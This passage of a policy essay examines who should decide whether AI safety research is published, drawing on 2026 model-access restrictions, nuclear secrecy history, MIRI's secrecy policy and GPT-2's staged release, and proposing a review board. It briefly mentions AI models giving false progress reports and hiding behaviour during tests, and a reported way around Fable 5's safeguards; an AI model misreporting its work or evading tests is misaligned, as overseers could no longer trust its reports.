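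The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 show what an ally can do with a secret it doesn't control. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that it was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, but he wouldn't name them. He said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA".

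Whitehouse didn't cite originator control, but his answers were consistent with it. The briefing still let him tell British organizations, with more authority than before, that the deadlines for replacing their encryption weren't optional. They had to take his word for it, as did any government that hadn't received its own briefing.

### From Anthropic through London to a third country

In April 2026 AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. According to Reuters, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. AISI announced on its blog that it had agreed with its Australian counterpart in May to share research findings, and that Britain and Germany had issued a joint statement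 on collaboration in June.

The finding about Mythos therefore went from Anthropic in San Francisco to an institute in London, and reached the Australian and German governments through the published evaluation, which anyone could read. It isn't publicly known whether either government also received unpublished details. Australia's agreement could allow it to receive them, but Anthropic might still have to consent.

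Publication probably spread the finding further than a private channel would have. It required no clearances or recipient lists, and France could use the result without asking anyone. But a foreign government could learn from the published result only that it should prepare. To check its own hospitals or banks against Mythos, it would have needed access to the model.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

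Access can also disappear quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to turn off both models for all customers to comply.

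AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The government was apparently concerned that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. AISI was well placed to give an independent opinion on this dispute, but the order barred its British staff from using the model.

Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the order ended that offer within days. The administration partly relented on June 26, but it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies (Chatham House's *The US government’s latest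 U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026)).

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). In a notice quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that nobody now needed a license for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". Reexport includes a British organization sending a controlled American technology on to Australia, so export law can limit what an ally passes on even when the technology isn't classified.

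The restriction lasted less than three weeks and covered only the use of two models, so AISI could still publish what it had already found. But allies had little warning. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order came before the government's new testing process could have started. Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign institutes doesn't make the United States any readier for a global crisis, because it weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in one.

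Access remained uneven after the controls ended. In September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to ITPro's summary of a Financial Times story. In the same week, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it had no access to 5.1 either (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Anthropic's decision may have been unrelated to the June order.

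### Britain after the 1946 cutoff

Britain has lost access to American technology before, and for much longer. In 1941 a committee of British scientists concluded that a uranium bomb was practical, and its report helped persuade the United States to take the idea seriously. The two countries combined their efforts under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and about two dozen scientists from Britain worked at Los Alamos. Each country also promised not to share information about the project with third parties without the other's consent.

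The Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear information "born secret", ended this partnership in August 1946. Congress didn't know it was breaking the Quebec Agreement, because the agreement was secret. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, later told Winston Churchill that Congress would not have passed it if it had seen the agreement.

Britain then built a bomb on its own. A small group of ministers secretly decided to do so in January 1947. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and engineers built reactors at Windscale in northern England to make plutonium. A 1948 arrangement restored some exchange of information with the Americans, including on health and safety, but not on weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

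By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, and Washington wanted closer cooperation with its allies. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapons design information with allies that had made "substantial progress" of their own, which in practice meant Britain. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July. Britain regained access after twelve years largely because it had shown that it could develop weapons without American information.

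The cutoff delayed Britain and made it repeat expensive work, but didn't stop it, because Britain had the scientists, the money and knowledge of the work done at Los Alamos. A similar cutoff in AI might hurt Britain's AISI more. AISI has skilled staff and its own methods, and it could continue to test open models. But it doesn't build the most advanced models, and Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

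McMahon's remark also illustrates the risk of private agreements, since a new administration or legislature can easily discard a promise it has never seen. The published agreements between governments and AI companies are mostly voluntary. The health and safety exchanges of 1948 are more encouraging because they show that two governments can share some safety information without sharing their most powerful technology.

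### Sharing with rivals

Governments sometimes share safety technology even with their enemies. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides gained from avoiding an accident and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked.

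Four risks affect where rivals could cooperate on AI safety. The work could advance the global frontier of AI capability, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

They apply these criteria to four areas. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and testing software. Evaluations measure what models can do and how safely they behave.

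| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

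Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on the other two areas, although they don't think rivals should avoid the other two. The ratings are expert judgments of risk alone, so an area with moderate risk might still be worth more than a safer one.

Evaluations, the allied network's main business, are among the harder things to share with a rival, partly because testers need to draw out a model's full abilities, and the same techniques can make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of how some models work. The network's 2026 guide includes advice on drawing out abilities, which rivals can also read. General advice probably reveals little, but an institute that discovered a much better technique would have reason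 to tell only its allies.

The four areas don't include new training methods, where capability spillover is likely to be largest. The imaginary method for truthful progress reports would do badly on both capability criteria. A government could instead share a test that detects false progress reports. A rival would then learn that its models had the fault, though not how to fix it. The rival's developers could still use the test score to train their models.

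## Who should decide what is released, and by what test

In the ten cases so far, the people who controlled release ranged from the researchers to a federal judge. Many of them had no written test, and few faced a real appeal.

| Case | Who decided | Stage | Test | Appeal | Did the information spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | Finished paper | None stated | None | Yes, through publication |
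| Induction heads | Anthropic | Finished paper | None stated | None | Yes, through publication |
| UK Alignment Project | The funder, case by case | Not fixed | None stated | None stated | Too early to tell |
| Hydrogen bomb article | A federal judge | Finished article | Likely harm to the country | Higher court, which never ruled | Yes, a newspaper printed much of it |
| H5N1 papers | US health department, then the journals | Submitted paper | Near-term misuse, or risks beyond any benefit | None in the US | Yes, the journals published it |
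| Cryptography papers in the 1980s | The authors, after NSA comments | Submitted paper | Harm to national security | Committee of five, advice only | Yes, through publication |
| Patent secrecy orders | A defense agency | Patent application | Disclosure would, or might, harm national security | Commerce secretary, in form | Mostly unknown |
| Developer information | Mainly the company that supplied it | Before and after testing | Commercial secrecy, under contract or law | People can challenge a refused request | Mostly not |
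| Halt to US test reports | White House officials, reportedly | Before the reports came out | National security, with no public criteria | None | Partly, through British reports |
| Sharing among allies | The company or government that supplied the finding | After one institute had it | The supplier's consent | None | Mainly through publication |

Several of the tests concern national security, and none mentions capability spillover. Most decisions also came after the work was complete, when the researchers had the most to lose.

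Secrecy failed most often when outsiders could produce the same information themselves, as with the hydrogen bomb article. Secrecy lasted longer when the information depended on access that only one company could give, as with tests of an unreleased model. Outsiders can discover a training method without anyone's permission, so it would probably be hard to keep secret for long. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 are a partial exception so far, but the public has known about them only briefly.

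The table may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because leaks can become famous cases while secrets that are kept may never become known. For example, outsiders can't tell how many of the thousands of US patent secrecy orders still protect a real secret.

### Openness and the race between developers

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers how openness would affect two problems. The control problem is how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls such AI uses it for the common good.

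Bostrom expects openness to speed up AI development only modestly. He worries more that it would make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay near the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to finish after the rest of the AI works. A developer a year ahead could wait for it and still be in front, but one only a month ahead would lose its lead. A close race also discourages safety methods that make a model slower or less capable.

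Outsiders can help make AI safe if they can see how it works. Bostrom suggests that safety research may gain more from their help than capability research does, because developers can more easily fool themselves about safety. A model that can't write a working program fails visibly, but an unsafe model may seem fine for a long time.

He concludes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. He doesn't say how much is too much, which is the main question capability spillover raises.

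Bostrom adds that early openness may do little harm, because anything published long before advanced AI arrives will have spread by then anyway. A project could therefore start open and close later, though it couldn't use its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits. A program funding research in late 2026 has much less reason to assume advanced AI is far away.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

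Bostrom's main concern is competition among developers, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, focus on deliberate misuse. They compare how much a publication helps people do harm with how much it helps others prevent it.

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have found the knowledge anyway or who can't use it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to discover it. A new idea is most useful to expert teams, code to less skilled ones, and trained weights to anyone who can't afford to train a model. A program worried about a leading rival would therefore achieve little by publishing a method but withholding the code, because the rival could write its own.

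Publishing a flaw helps defenders only if a good fix exists and people can adopt it. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the patch to users automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths, who were used to secrecy, called him irresponsible.

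AI misuse often exploits social habits, which can be even harder to change than physical locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this will happen more often than in computer security.

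The framework doesn't account for faster AI progress or the general benefits of open science, so it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a result with capability spillover. The Goldilocks zone is still useful because it draws attention to developers that could use a method but would not have invented it.

### The case for full transparency

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research needs more openness than other AI research. Most AI papers show that a model can do something, but an alignment paper often has to show that a model won't do something, even if people try to provoke it or the model hides its behavior during tests. One team's experiments are weak evidence for such a claim, so other teams need to try to disprove it.

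Alignment papers seldom cite outside checks on their claims. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 28%.

Navaie would have researchers register their plans in advance and normally release their code, data, trained models and test procedures. But exceptions are possible, and a "disclosure ladder" sets out four levels:

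- Public release of the code, the testing procedure and the main results.
- Public release with sensitive parts removed, such as model weights or details of an attack.
- Controlled access for approved outsiders who want to replicate or attack the result.
- Delayed release, with an immediate announcement that the material exists and why it is being held back.

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. The imaginary team with the method for truthful progress reports could publish its honesty tests and keep the training recipe private. Approved outsiders could then check whether the team's model was honest, but without the recipe they couldn't find out whether the method also works on other models, which is what most developers would want to know.

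### A simple release test

To decide about a particular result, a program has to compare the harm that secrecy would prevent with the safety benefit that secrecy would cost. As a first approximation, withholding is worthwhile when

c × (1 − p) > s × (1 − q)

where

- c is the harm from the capability that release would give others,
- p is the chance that others will find the result soon anyway,
- s is the safety benefit of release, in the same units as c, and
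- q is the share of that benefit that restricted sharing would keep.

The table applies this test to two results: a way to detect false progress reports, and the imaginary method for making the reports truthful. All the numbers are invented.

| | Detection test | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability harm (c) | 5 | 60 |
| Chance of rediscovery (p) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Safety benefit (s) | 30 | 40 |
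| Share kept by restricted sharing (q) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Harm prevented by withholding | 3.5 | 18 |
| Benefit lost by withholding | 18 | 20 |
| Decision | Publish | Publish, narrowly |

The decision to release the detection test is easy, because the capability harm would have to be more than five times as large to reverse it. The decision is similarly easy for some other safety results. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives carefully defined risk thresholds as an example of information developers may want to share even with competitors.

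The decision about the training method is much less secure, because it depends on two numbers that nobody could estimate precisely enough to settle it. If the chance of rediscovery is 0.6 instead of 0.7, withholding prevents 24 units of harm and becomes the better choice. Withholding is also better if restricted sharing keeps 60% of the benefit instead of 50%.

It is also unclear what should count toward p. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the chance that another group will soon publish the same result, because every group could use that excuse. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose most of the 0.7 comes from academics who might publish, and the chance that a rival company finds the method independently is 0.3. Withholding then prevents 42 units of harm, more than twice the benefit lost.

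If another team is about to publish the same result, developers will soon get the safety benefit as well as the capability, so both sides of the inequality shrink and the decision matters less. If a rival is about to find the method and keep it private, the rival gains the capability anyway, but nobody else gets the safety benefit unless the program publishes. Only the second case clearly favors publication, so a program should estimate how likely the developers it worries about are to find the result by themselves.

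The formula also assumes that restricted sharing does no harm, but the recipients would use the training method for longer jobs too. If companies on the approved list would cause half the capability harm, withholding prevents only 9 units of harm in the original example, and publication is better by a wide margin.

Finally, people disagree about whether c is positive. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people alive today may see faster progress as a major benefit if advanced AI could greatly extend their lives. A review board can't resolve that disagreement with more careful estimates.

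The release test is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation. Reviewers could try a range of values for each number and withhold a result for long only if the test favors withholding it under nearly all of them. For a close case like the training method, a short delay might be reasonable, because a program can publish a paper later but can't take it back.

### Secrecy by default at MIRI

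The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies AI alignment, adopted a much stronger policy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen in the debate over harmful uses of AI.

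MIRI's director, Nate Soares, explained that basic alignment research might spill over in ways nobody could predict. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for an answer, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing systems that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take a very long time to find out.

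Soares also thought worrying about publication made his colleagues less creative. Some avoided whole areas of thought because they might lead to dangerous ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The new policy let them share ideas with each other first and consider the risks of wider release later. His other reasons were mostly practical. MIRI was in a hurry, explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted many outsiders would find them useful.

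He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get useful criticism, and it would do less to help alignment researchers elsewhere. It would also have to spend time and effort keeping secrets. But on balance he expected the policy to speed up the research considerably.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a mistake in the theory. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* repeated this assessment and said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

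MIRI judged the research a failure but did not blame secrecy in either update. Most ambitious research fails, even when it is published. But secrecy made this failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post, says that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it didn't work. Other groups could waste years on the same approaches.

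A public program would find such a policy even harder to defend, because taxpayers couldn't tell whether it was making dangerous discoveries or none at all. It should at least publish its failures, since a method that doesn't work usually has little capability to spill over.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. OpenAI withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the versions in stages, ending with the largest in November, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

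Before the last stage, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. They wanted to show that partial release was futile because a malicious group could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that computer security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a software flaw. But the comparison is limited because no patch protects people from convincing text.

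Researchers at the University of Washington tried another kind of partial release with Grover, a model they designed to generate fake news so that others could learn to detect it. They published the code and at first gave the largest weights only to researchers who asked by email. They also found that filtering out the articles their detector recognized left ones that were harder to detect, which adds to the case for keeping a trained detector private.

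Judging by GPT-2, staged release can delay wider access to a capability by months, but not years, when competent outsiders know how to build something similar. Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything at once.

A public alignment program would have to stage its releases differently from OpenAI, which could explain its work while withholding the weights because it was mainly worried about people using the finished model. With the hypothetical training method, the main danger comes from the recipe. The team could publish evidence that the method works first and the recipe later, but the announcement alone would encourage others to look for the recipe.

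### Five possible deciders

The cases suggest five candidates for making the decision. None of them is good in every respect.

| Decider | Expertise | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Know the method best, but not always who could misuse it | Publication helps their careers | To colleagues and, weakly, to the funder |
| Funder | Knows all its projects and may have technical staff | Wants visible success, and its partners may profit | To government and donors |
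| Independent board | Depends on its members | Little to gain either way if members have no conflicts of interest | Through published reasons and appeals |
| Security agency | Knows about rivals and threats, but less about alignment | More likely to face blame for a leak than for lost research | Mostly behind closed doors |
| Minister | Usually has little technical knowledge | Political and commercial pressure | To parliament and voters |

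Researchers should not make the final decision on whether to release a result with large capability spillover, because ambition can cloud their judgment, as Martin Hellman admitted it had clouded his. A security agency has the opposite bias, toward secrecy, and may also want to exploit the discovery itself.

Ministers are formally the most accountable, since voters can remove their government, but voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. A minister may also be tempted to hide results that embarrass the government or a favored company.

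An independent board should probably decide whether particular papers are released. The biosecurity board that reviewed the H5N1 papers published its test, its vote and the dissenters' arguments, which none of the security agencies in these cases did. Its main weakness was that it could only advise, and the government hadn't prepared a way to carry out its recommendations.

Navaie proposes a small committee for each restriction, consisting of the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. All of them would sign a public record of the decision, so critics would know whom to hold responsible. But the lead researcher has a personal stake in the outcome, so a public program should let the researcher explain the work without voting on the restriction.

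Navaie's committee would also need to consider whether a release would make AI models more capable. Its form covers who could misuse the material, how likely that is and how to reduce the risk. A training method could raise little concern on those points and still give every developer much stronger models.

### A procedure for a public program

A program could combine such a board with early screening and strict time limits. The limits below are only suggestions.

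1. Before awarding a grant, the program asks whether the project could make models more capable or cheaper to train, and who would need the details. It puts most projects on an ordinary track and the few risky ones on a sensitive track, where it can delay publication.
2. During the research, each team tests its method for both safety and capability. It tells the program if the capability gain exceeds a threshold in the grant agreement.
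3. Each team sends its paper to the program 30 days before publication. Staff have 10 days to refer it to the board, and if they don't, the team can publish.
4. The board uses the remaining 20 days to hear from the team and, where relevant, a security agency. It chooses full publication, partial release, restricted sharing or delay.
5. If the board recommends or imposes a restriction, it gives written reasons for each estimate in the release test. A public log records the type of restriction, who approved it and when it ends.
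6. The team or an outsider can appeal. A new panel, with at least half its members new to the case, decides within 30 days.
7. A restriction ends after six months unless the board finds new reasons to extend it.

The public log and the new appeal panel come from Navaie's proposal. Review of a disputed paper would take about 60 days, including an immediate appeal. In 1980 the US National Science Foundation also set a 60-day limit for reviewing Leonard Adleman's cryptography results.

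The program needs two tracks partly because of US export law. Researchers can lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls if they accept a funder's veto over publication. The board could therefore only advise teams on the ordinary track, which would remain free to publish. Teams on the sensitive track would accept possible delays from the start and apply early for any licenses they needed.

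A security agency could give the board evidence but could not overrule it informally. If the agency wanted a longer or stricter restriction, it would have to classify the result or use any other legal power it had. A minister overruling the board would have to do so in writing and inform the legislature.

### Objections to the procedure

The most practical objection is that the board would rarely find anything. It would probably have passed the early papers on RLHF and induction heads, and even the NSA's reviewers objected to very few cryptography papers. A program might check hundreds of harmless papers to delay one dangerous result by six months. This is a good reason to keep the first check short, but a 10-day wait may be worthwhile to catch a result as obvious as a tenfold cut in training costs.

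Researchers could also evade the process. A team that feared a delay might avoid testing for capability, or describe its method as pure safety research. The most talented researchers might refuse public money and join a company that doesn't send its results to an outside board. The public would lose both the research and any say over its release. The program could reduce this problem by paying for the capability tests and delaying very few papers.

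Restricted sharing may be unfair, because the developers that most need a safety method are often the largest companies. Taxpayers could pay for a capability advantage that universities and smaller companies don't get. This would concentrate power over advanced AI and so worsen Bostrom's political problem. The board might sometimes do better to publish a method, or to withhold it from everyone for a few months, than to give it to a select group.

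Some people would find the procedure too weak, because a restriction would normally end after six months even if the result could bring dangerous AI years closer. MIRI expected that some of its ideas might need very long delays. The board could renew a restriction, but it would need new reasons each time, and people who fear an AI takeover might think the original reason was enough. Their position would be stronger if a program could expect to keep a training method secret for years, but for most methods it probably can't, so a longer restriction would mainly hold back the researchers who obey it.

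Critics of government secrecy have the opposite worry, that officials could use a review system to hide results that are merely inconvenient. Officials could also make a voluntary system compulsory, as George Davida feared in the 1980s. The written reasons, public log and appeals would make abuse easier to spot, but they can't prevent it if officials ignore the procedure. An informal instruction was reportedly enough to halt the US test reports in 2026, and a government could silence a board in the same way. A board set up by law, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to push aside than one that exists only in a funder's guidelines.
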